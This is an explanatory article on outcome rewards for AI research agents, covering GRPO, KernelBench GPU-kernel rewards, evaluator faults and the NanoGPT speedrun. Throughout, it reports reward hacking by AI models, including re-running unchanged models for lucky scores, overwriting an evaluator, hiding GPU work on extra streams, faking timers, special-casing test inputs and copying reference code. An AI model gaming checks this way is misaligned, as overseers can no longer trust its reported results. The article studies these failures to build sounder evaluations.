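# Rewarding AI researchers for checkable results in machine learning

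## What it means to reward research by its outcome

Research in machine learning is largely experimental. A researcher changes a training method or a piece of code, trains a model, and measures whether the model has improved. AI agents, which are language models with access to files, a command line and often a cluster of processors, now do parts of this work. Because the experiments run on computers, a program can often score their results. An *outcome reward* is a number that a program computes from the result of a piece of work, without judging how the agent did the work. Examples include the running time of a piece of code, a trained model's accuracy on a test, and the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to do what it should refuse.

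A process reward scores the intermediate steps rather than the final result. For example, a second model might grade each line of a proof. With human ratings, a person's opinion replaces a program's check of the result, and developers often train another model to imitate those opinions.

Outcome rewards are cheap and need no human annotator. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) examined 58 studies and found that these rewards largely don't deserve their reputation for being hard to game.

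Developers use these rewards in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can use the reward to update a model's weights, or they can leave the weights fixed and have the model keep trying for a higher score.

### Training on a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the score comes from an automatic check, such as running unit tests on a program or comparing the answer to a sum with the correct number, rather than from a model of human preferences.

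In training, the model is given a prompt, such as a request to make some code run faster, and produces several complete attempts at the task. Each attempt, from prompt to scored result, is a *rollout*. For a research agent, one rollout may include reading files, editing code and running experiments. A program scores every rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A raw score says little until something shows what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, takes the other rollouts for the same prompt as its yardstick and computes an *advantage* for each:

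A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the success is 7/8 above the mean and each failure is 1/8 below it. If seven in eight succeed, each success is only 1/8 above the mean. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which omits the division, gives the general values for k rollouts as (k−1)/k for a lone success and 1/k for each success when only one rollout fails. A rare success changes the model much more than a routine one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which *Know What You Know* (2026) calls advantage collapse.

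The last step is to update the model with a *policy gradient*, a training rule that makes actions more likely in proportion to how much better than expected they scored, and less likely if they scored worse. (The "policy" is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action.) GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that every token in a rollout, meaning every word fragment the model wrote, receives the same advantage. If a rollout with one good idea and forty useless steps scores better than expected, the update reinforces all forty-one alike, which is the problem of credit assignment.

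### Search by a fixed model

*Hill-climbing* uses the same score but doesn't change the model's weights. The model proposes something, a program scores it and returns the score to the model as text, and the model tries again. Progress is recorded outside the model, for example in a leaderboard or the best code so far.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used outcome rewards both to guide search with a fixed model and to train a model, on the same tasks. In one task, a language model proposed ways to improve the training of a small model on mathematics problems, other software implemented and ran the ideas, and the small model's accuracy was the reward. Search raised the best accuracy from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4% within ten rounds. The researchers also trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose ideas, using 256 ideas per round and giving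 zero reward to any whose code failed. Average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. On a second task, two stock ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. Simple ideas seldom crash, so a reward averaged over all proposals favours them. The results don't allow a fair comparison of the two methods, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 models and the training used a smaller one. They do show that training can raise the average score without producing a better discovery.

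Much of the evidence on research agents concerns hill-climbing. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents as search strategies on 18 research tasks. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve pair a language model's proposals with an automatic evaluator. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count both among the field's better-audited successes. These results show what a given model finds when its attempts are scored, but not how training the model on that score would change its behavior.

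### The five parts of an outcome reward

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) defines a machine learning research task as a description, a dataset, starter code with a baseline, and an evaluation procedure that turns any submission into one number. Most of the difficulty is in the evaluation procedure, which requires five design choices: what the agent submits, how to measure it, what to compare the result with, how to handle noise, and how to keep the test data from the agent.

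All five appear in a hill-climbing experiment from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each tries to train one undesirable behaviour, such as deception, out of a small open model. An agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and receives a score. It repeats this for up to 48 hours.

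The agent submits a set of trained weights, which a separate evaluator loads and tests. If it submitted answers to test questions instead, it could fit the answers without changing the model. A manuscript is even weaker evidence, because its claims may rest on a poor baseline or on one lucky result out of many, and readers often can't reproduce the runs. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to do so. Gupta and Joshi report a small example of the problem with checking only answers. The designers of a logic benchmark wanted models to infer general rules, but their checker tested only the predicted labels. After training, models listed labels without inducing a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

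A sound artefact does not help if the measurement is faulty. The second task of Si and colleagues used validation loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Several times during development, models proposed changes to the attention mechanism, the part of the language model that draws on other positions in the text. These changes gave the language model access to future tokens, so it could get a low loss without predicting anything. The researchers prevented this with an evaluation function that predicts one token at a time.

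For the reference point, Chen and colleagues use the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is the top of the scale. On a scale that ends at 1.0, a model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap. If standard methods had first raised the baseline to 0.60, the same 0.70 would close only a quarter of the gap. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found published comparisons that allowed the trained model many attempts per question and the base model one or five. When they matched budgets, prompts and dataset versions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or vanished.

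Luck also affects every such score. On a test of 200 questions, about the average size in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. An agent can exploit this by resubmitting the same model. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the experiment's 1,601 methods, and 26 of those involved re-running an unchanged model in case it scored higher. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating submission reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run. A milder version of the problem affects honest search, because the winning score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and so is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge.

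Isolation means that the agent cannot read the test data or alter the test. Chen and colleagues keep their held-out data under a separate user account and return only aggregate scores. In the most extreme failure in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model in training could overwrite its own evaluator. It exploited this in 99.9% of cases and solved 1.2% of the problems.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Even a well-built reward measures a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of the one that matters. For example, validation loss is a proxy for how useful a language model is. *Reward hacking* is raising the score in a way that the reward's designers did not intend and would reject. The leaked tokens and the overwritten evaluator are examples.

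The damage from a reward hack depends on how the developer uses the reward. In a search, the hack spoils one leaderboard entry, which a person can remove if they notice it. Training on the reward can teach the model to keep hacking, because each update reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

How often a checker errs turns out to matter less than whether the model can learn to set off the error. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, at random. A good answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a bad one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them, which drives learning, shrinks from 1 to

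J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

As long as J stays above zero, good answers still earn more reward than bad ones, and the model should still learn, only more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But J does not fully predict the result, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. In another experiment, researchers planted a fault that made the checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Success fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When a planted fault fired only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

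### One study, taken apart

In a study of whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive, a program can check the success of some steps but not others. The steps it can check are *verifiable subtasks*. Researchers also call these tasks crisp and the others fuzzy.

| Step | Can a program score it? | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | No | Whether the answer is worth having |
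| Choose a benchmark | No | Whether it measures deception |
| Write and run the training code | Yes: the run finishes and yields a working model | Whether the code implements the intended method |
| Compare deception scores before and after | Yes | Why the score moved |
| Check that capability holds | Partly | Losses too small for the test to detect |
| Decide what follows | No | Whether anyone should use the method |

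For deception, Chen and colleagues' agents hill-climbed on three parts of a benchmark called MASK. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores lying by comparing what a model says under pressure to assert something false with the belief it gives in response to separate neutral questions. A language model reduces each response to a definite position, and a program counts a lie if the positions conflict. A sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie, so the benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy. On 150 examples, the automatic result agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time, so roughly one verdict in seven differed from the manual label even though a program does the final scoring.

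Higher agreement would not establish that the benchmark measures deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a MASK prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance that included stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK counts this as a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models about plausibility, the models rated most sets of MASK prompts much lower than prompts from real users, though Gemma was an exception. A false statement may also be a trained reflex, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs to know something about the model's beliefs and goals. *From Hallucination to Scheming*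 (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of measuring strategic deception to goal-directedness. Repeating the test would not solve the problem, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while missing much of what it is meant to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

The objection is weaker against a narrower claim. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false, which is close to what MASK tests. They also inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand before admitting any benchmark, so the agents' scores depend on human judgement.

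A model's lying rate can fall without the model becoming more honest. Ren and colleagues do not count evasive answers as lies, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that learned to dodge every question would score perfectly. A designer can add a penalty for evasion, but only after someone notices that evasive answers go unpenalised.

Chen and colleagues run a capability check that rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests lies wholly below the untrained model's. Their winning deception method passed, even though its score for following instructions fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The check catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, and the researchers say it rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

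The agents' top deception method also beat the untrained model on DeceptionBench, a benchmark that the agents never saw. This makes it less likely that they had merely fitted MASK. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer deciding whether to use the method would need to know whether they do, and would still have to weigh fewer lies under pressure against a model that may follow instructions less well.

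## Faster GPU code as a reward

A running time is much easier to interpret than a lying rate. Neural networks train and run on GPUs, processors that perform thousands of calculations at once. A small program called a *kernel* carries out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A kernel that produces the same output in less time makes the whole model cheaper to train or run. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, or in Triton, a higher-level language that resembles Python. Writing them takes a long time, even for experts. FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the attention mechanism in Transformers, appeared five years after the Transformer architecture, and adapting it to Nvidia's Hopper GPUs took two more years.

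Speed also looks like an ideal reward because a program can compare a new GPU kernel's output with that of existing code and then time both. The ratio of the two times can be used to rank correct kernels by speed, whereas a unit test would pass them all.

### KernelBench

Most studies of kernel writing use *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 problems. Each problem gives the model a working implementation in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, and the exact size of the inputs. The model must write a faster replacement. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures. Sequences allow *fusion*, which merges several operations into one kernel.

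The evaluator runs both versions on five random inputs, compares the outputs, and times each version repeatedly. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the new kernel's time. The benchmark's metric, fast_p, is the share of problems on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds p:

fast_p = (1/N) · Σ 1[correct_i and speedup_i > p]

Suppose a model attempts ten problems and gets seven right. Its code is faster than PyTorch on four of those seven, and more than twice as fast on one. The model's fast_0 is 70%, its fast_1 is 40% and its fast_2 is 10%. At the start of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had a fast_1 of 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 2% on Level 3. A kernel that is 1% faster counts as much towards fast_1 as one that is ten times faster, which later mattered in training.

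### Turning speed into a training signal

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open model, on 180 KernelBench problems. They scored each kernel with

S = 0.3 · correct + correct · (T_baseline / T_kernel)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct kernel at half PyTorch's speed scores 0.8, and one at twice its speed scores 2.3. The researchers chose the 0.3 by experiment. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed too little, and with no bonus the reward also stopped rising. They tried rewarding code that merely compiled, and the model learned to write code that compiled without necessarily giving the right answer.

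Programmers revise kernels after timing them, so Kevin's training did the same. Each rollout had four turns, and the model saw the result of one turn before writing the next. The reward for a turn was its own score plus a discounted sum of the later ones:

R_t = S_t + 0.4 · S_{t+1} + 0.4² · S_{t+2} + …

In a test run the researchers describe, the first kernel ran at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed, the second failed to compile, the third ran at 0.61 times and the fourth at 1.19 times. Their scores are 1.36, 0, 0.91 and 1.49, but under the training rule the four turns would earn about 1.60, 0.60, 1.51 and 1.49. The failed turn gets credit because better kernels followed it, whether or not it helped to produce them.

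On 100 problems kept out of training, the share with a correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the mean speedup, counting failures as zero, rose from 0.53x to 1.10x. A version trained without revision also reached 82% but only 0.85x, so training over several turns improved speed but not correctness compared with that version. These figures are for the best of 16 attempts of eight turns each. The average attempt reached 0.40x, so much of the final performance came from repeated search with the trained model.

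*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined search with training. Its prompts contained earlier kernels with their speedups, and the model had to analyze why one was faster before writing its own. The reward for one timing was T_reference / T_kernel, and the final reward was a median over many timings. After the researchers had repaired several faults, the kernels averaged a 3.12x speedup across the 250 KernelBench problems on an Nvidia A100, with a median of 1.42x. A few very large speedups, up to 120x, pull the mean above the median. In one real 64x speedup, the reference multiplied a diagonal matrix by a full matrix, and the new code got the same result by scaling each row.

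For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search with fixed models. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached a mean speedup of 1.41x and a median of 1.17x. Li and colleagues' model had a mean of 1.36x and a median of 1.09x before reinforcement learning. Training on speed helped, but much less on the typical problem than the mean suggests.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton kernels. Their first reward was

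R = C + C · min(T_reference / T_kernel, 3)

where C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise. The cap at 3 limits the damage from a false timing, though it would also give the 64x kernel no more than a 3x one. During training, fast_1 kept climbing while fast_1.2 stalled after about 100 steps. The model had learned to replace some trivial step, such as a sum, and leave the expensive operations to PyTorch. The result was correct and very slightly faster. Liu and colleagues call this *lazy optimization*. In one example, the model's own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time.

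They then added a term for the share of GPU time spent in kernels that the model had written:

R = C + C · min(T_reference / T_kernel, 3) + C · (T_generated / T_total)

They also discarded every training sample in which this share was below 30%, and some of those between 30% and 40%. On Level 2, the smaller model's fast_1.2 rose from 5.6% to 20.0% after reinforcement learning. The larger model reached 25.6%, close to Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 26.7% and GPT-5's 28.6%.

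The new term has an obvious weakness, since a kernel can increase its share of the running time by running more slowly. Liu and colleagues answer that the speedup term dominates, and the algebra mostly supports them. If T_reference is the running time of the whole reference, T_generated is the time spent in the model's kernels, and T_other is the time spent in code the model left alone, the speedup and the share add up to (T_reference + T_generated) / (T_other + T_generated). This sum falls as the kernels slow down, provided T_other is less than T_reference. Slowing down raises the reward only if that condition fails or the speedup is already above the cap. A harder problem is that leaving an operation alone can be good engineering. Nvidia's library already has very fast convolutions, which the small models struggled to match, and a sensible programmer would keep them.

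### How a kernel can score well without being fast

KernelBench's evaluator ran the PyTorch reference first and then the model's kernel, which reused the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the output would therefore pass the comparison, because the rest of the memory already held the correct values. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

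Other faults involve timing. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench timed only the main stream. If a kernel put its work on a second stream, the main stream finished almost at once and the timer stopped while the calculation was still running. In Li and colleagues' first training runs, 82 of the 250 kernels did this, and the measured overall speedup was 18x although the computation was no faster. The repaired evaluator waits for every stream to finish before it stops the timer.

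Users on GitHub found another timing fault in the same project. A kernel could return an object that looked like a finished result but did no calculation until something read its values. The correctness check was the first to read them, and it ran after the timing had ended, so the measured time left out the calculation. Li and colleagues now require an ordinary output tensor (an array of numbers) with memory already allocated. Their model also cached old results and reduced the size of the problem it was supposed to solve.

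A model can also earn reward by copying the reference. The copy is always correct and runs at 1.0x the reference's speed, so it earns 1.3 under Kevin's formula, while a genuine kernel that runs at 0.9x earns 1.2. Baronio and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter model often copy PyTorch code and sometimes wrap a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch.

GRPO makes this worse when real successes are rare. If one of 16 rollouts copies the reference and the other 15 score zero, the mean reward is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the copy's advantage is about 3.9. If the only nonzero score came from a kernel with a real fivefold speedup, that kernel would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward. The researchers switched to a stronger base model and gave zero reward to any kernel that contained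 PyTorch operators or an error handler.

A ban on certain words is easy to get around. AutoTriton, an earlier model, trained under a rule that required a Triton kernel to appear in the code. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of its Level 1 answers were still hacks, such as code that defined a kernel but never called it. Their own environment records which kernels run. With this check, the share of hacked answers on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3% during training. Without it, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. There may still be kinds of hacks that the check cannot detect.

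The score can mislead even when the model does nothing wrong. Launching a kernel takes time before any calculation starts. Suppose the launch takes 10 µs and the computation 2 µs. A model that halves the computation reduces the total from 12 µs to 11 µs:

12 / 11 ≈ 1.09

If a kernel takes 10 µs to launch and 2 µs to compute, halving the computation time gives a speedup of 12 / 11 ≈ 1.09, and even instantaneous computation would give only 12 / 10 = 1.2. Timing errors also matter more in such short runs, where an error of 1 µs is as large as the whole improvement from halving. With inputs large enough to need 2,000 µs of computation, halving that time would give 2,010 / 1,010 ≈ 1.99. Many KernelBench problems had inputs so small that launch time dominated. Baronio and colleagues enlarged the inputs and added new test problems only if the reference code ran for more than 100 µs.

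### Noisy clocks

Identical code takes different amounts of time on different runs, especially when other programs share the machine, and this can corrupt a reward based on speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on solutions to programming-contest problems, which ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs. It ranked each solution's speed against human submissions. Re-running unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training moved its ranking by 41.2 percentage points on average, enough to make a fast solution look mediocre.

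The researchers moved the timing to separate machines that isolated each run. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide a ranking. The researchers also wrote larger tests and kept only problems on which correct human solutions differed clearly in speed. Timings on the isolated machines still drifted as the load changed. Correcting for this drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

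They also trained with larger batches to average out more of the noise, and discarded results more than 30 training steps old because the timing machines might have changed since. They stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. With that division, if 15 of 16 equally good solutions record the same time and the other happens to record a slightly faster time, it gets an advantage of 3.9, the same as a real breakthrough would get.

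Qwen 2.5 7B was scored on the share of its answers that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. Training on correctness alone gave 18.0%, and adding a reward for raw running time on the original tests gave at most 18.9%. With better tests, a correctness-only reward gave 20.6%, while a plain timing reward gave 21.7% but made correctness worse. The best reward based on ranking against human solutions reached 31.3% without reducing the share of correct answers. So the measurement repairs were necessary, but most of the gain came from changing how the reward used the measurements.

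On GPUs, Li and colleagues took similar precautions. Each kernel had a GPU to itself, and the evaluator ran it and the reference in random order for 30 minutes. The reward was the median of seven averages. They threw out measurements whose averages disagreed too much and remeasured any speedup above 3x on a second GPU, since large false speedups still appeared occasionally. At 30 minutes each, timing 16 rollouts takes eight GPU-hours.

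### What the 2026 audits found

Models have improved greatly since KernelBench appeared, and several groups have tested whether the reported speedups are real. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven models on Nvidia H200 GPUs. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging a 1.43x speedup under the standard rules. Under stricter rules it averaged 0.88x, and no model averaged more than 1x at any level.

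Most of the fall came from speeding up the reference, which had been slow enough to inflate the score. By default, the benchmark ran PyTorch without TF32, a mode that multiplies matrices much faster on modern GPUs by using slightly less precise numbers. Turning it on takes one line of code, and doing so cut GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 1.67x to 0.88x.

The rest came from hidden tests. KernelBench draws its random inputs between 0 and 1, so none is negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374x. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that failed on any version. If the other 99 problems in a set of 100 ran at 1x, one such kernel would raise the ordinary mean to 4.7x, but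 the geometric mean, which Zhang and colleagues use, to only about 1.06x.

The kernels are more useful than their 0.88x average suggests. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger PyTorch baseline on 52% of Level 1 problems and 65% of Level 2 problems, and a programmer can keep PyTorch for the others. The models wrote each kernel from a single prompt, without seeing any timings, and the score used the best of five samples. Systems that revise their work may do better. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which applies large-scale reinforcement learning to an agent with development tools, reports consistent gains over torch.compile, PyTorch's optimizing compiler. torch.compile is harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch. When Liu and colleagues switched to it as the baseline, their larger model's fast_1.2 on Level 2 dropped from 25.6% to 1.9%, and GPT-5's from 28.6% to 3.6%.

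Agents that search for faster kernels also cheat without further training on the reward. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of agent submissions (589). The most common exploit, in 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result back. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times, 2.5% hid work on extra streams, and 1.6% replayed a stored answer. *KernelGenBench* (2026) also caught submissions that called the library function they were supposed to replace.

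### What a speed reward requires and leaves out

*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit only if the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel. To validate the output, the evaluator needs varied hidden inputs and clean memory. To attribute the time correctly, it must wait for all the work to finish and keep its timing code out of the agent's reach. A meaningful speedup also requires a competitive reference, inputs large enough that launch overhead doesn't dominate the measured time, and repeatable timings.

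Another approach is to time the kernel where people will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the kernel in a complete framework for running language models and measures how quickly the model produces its first token and each later one. Work hidden on another stream then either delays the tokens or produces wrong ones. This kind of test also shows whether a faster kernel matters to the user. If an operation takes 2% of the total time, making it ten times faster saves less than 2%.

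A reward for faster GPU code needs an explicit rule on numerical precision, because a model cannot infer from run times which precision is allowed. SOL-ExecBench treats a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers as cheating, while Zhang and colleagues include a reduced-precision mode in their baseline because practitioners use it routinely. Both choices are reasonable. The rule also needs to set the allowed error. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ to reflect production needs, and a kernel that passes at the first setting may fail at the second.

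A speed reward also depends on the machine and input size used to measure it. In its test run, Kevin reached 1.93x on the seventh turn by hard-coding the convolution size, which let the compiler unroll the loops. This optimization is legitimate, but the kernel would need changing for another size. DeepSeek-R1's Level 2 kernels from early 2025 beat PyTorch on 36% of problems on one Nvidia GPU and 47% on another. Li and colleagues' kernels carried over better to other GPUs, with a median speedup of 1.42x on the A100 they were optimized for and between 1.18x and 1.34x on four other GPU models.

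None of the three training rewards includes memory use, and in Zhang and colleagues' audit, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak GPU memory than PyTorch. The rewards also leave out readability, so a kernel that nobody can maintain gets the same reward as an equally fast one that another programmer can understand and repair.

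## Faster training runs as a reward

A faster kernel is useful if it shortens the training run that uses it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Keller Jordan founded in 2024, times the whole run. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The score is the time taken to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. At that loss, the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among e^3.28 ≈ 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants can change the architecture, the training schedule or the GPU code, but not the data, the hardware or the target. A medium track uses a model of about 350 million parameters and a target of 2.92.

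A separate optimizer track counts training steps instead of seconds. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the gradient, which shows how each weight affects the loss, into a change in the weights. On this track contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial weights. Most start from Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun itself. An ordinary update to a weight matrix is large in a few directions and tiny in the others. Muon evens these out by pushing the update's singular values, which measure its size in each direction, towards 1. The track's baseline code does this by repeatedly applying

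p(σ) = 2σ − 1.5σ³ + 0.5σ⁵

A singular value of 0.10 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

Counting steps removes timing noise, but it ignores how long each step takes. A method that used 5% fewer steps but doubled the time per step could set a record on the optimizer track, but it would be far too slow for the timed one.

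### Why a fixed target makes a cleaner reward

The speedrun measures speedup directly, which is easier to interpret than the main alternative, rewarding the lowest loss on a fixed budget. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated system working with a fixed budget lowered a small model's loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. Few readers could tell whether that is a lot, and Recursive also gives the result as a 1.3x speedup to the same loss.

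A fixed target also makes different kinds of improvement comparable. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a student team's account of a record attempt, shows how contestants trade a better model for a shorter run. The team changed the attention mechanism so that each part of it could learn to remove information the model already had. These are averages over ten runs on H200 GPUs:

| Version | Steps | Time | Final loss |
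|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record code | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
| Same code, fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 (fails) |
| New attention, fewer steps | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss above the target. The new attention added 1.09 seconds of calculation and brought the loss back below the target, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds.

The loss target also determines whether lower numerical precision is acceptable, whereas kernel benchmarks need a separate rule for this. Record holders do part of the calculation in 8-bit numbers, which is allowed if the model still reaches a loss of 3.28. Each accepted record becomes the next one to beat, and contestants must show over repeated runs that the average loss is below the target.

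The drawback is the hard cutoff at 3.28. A run that ends at 3.281 earns nothing, and one that ends at 3.20 earns no more than one that ends at 3.279, so contestants have a reason to tune their runs to barely meet the cutoff.

### Two years of records

The NanoGPT speedrun started from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 training code, which took 45 minutes to run. The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, as a contributor recounts in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. The student team submitted a time of 81.2 seconds in May, and in June Recursive claimed 77.5 seconds for its automated system. The competition keeps the code for every record, so *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) can test whether agents reproduce 19 of the advances.

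In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the first 77 records. With help from Claude Code, its researcher read the code change behind each record and graded the depth of the idea. Upgrading a library or changing a setting counted as shallow, an adaptation that needed expertise as moderate, and a novel idea as deep. A breakthrough was a new research contribution that others widely adopted. The researcher also recorded whether the contributor had imported the idea from a paper or library, adapted it, or invented it.

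Imported ideas produced a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas 3.0x and invented ideas 1.6x, which multiply to roughly the total of 31x. Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21x, which leaves about 1.5x for the deeper ones. One contributor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch library. The grading leaves out the work of writing the library, so it makes progress look easier than it was. Borrowing also became less common as the record fell. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later ones were inventions.

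The official history credits four of the 77 records to AI agents, each alongside a human:

- Hiverge improved distributed training and the gating of skip connections, which carry information past some of the model's layers.
- Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster improved how kernels access memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and trained on short sequences first. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

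METR graded none of the four agent records as deep, and all four used imported or adapted ideas. This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about one time in five. Nobody has disclosed how much people directed these agents, how much computing the work took or how many attempts failed.

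### What an agent's speedup is worth in money

A record shows that an agent found an improvement, but not whether using the agent was a cheap way to find it. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

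METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors put the time they had spent on six records at 142 hours, including failed ideas, for a total speedup of 9.8%. Together with a language model's estimates for the other records, this suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is roughly $2,500. If A(x) is an agent's speedup in percent after it has spent x dollars, the horizon is the point x* at which

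A(x*) = x* / 2,500

METR then had six models try to speed up record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and gave each up to $10,000 for model calls and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR re-ran the code many times, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the longest. $3,300 of human work would buy a speedup of about 1.3%. Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. METR equates these gains to one or two human contributions.

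The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% speedup is assumed to cost a person. Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120 if the cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. Of the two best models, Opus 4.8 leads at $2,500 and $10,000, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at $1,000, with a horizon of $160. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, since it left out the research that contributors borrowed and much of the time they spent thinking. Its own set-up was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70–90% of most budgets. Both biases make the agents look worse, although METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would change the horizon much.

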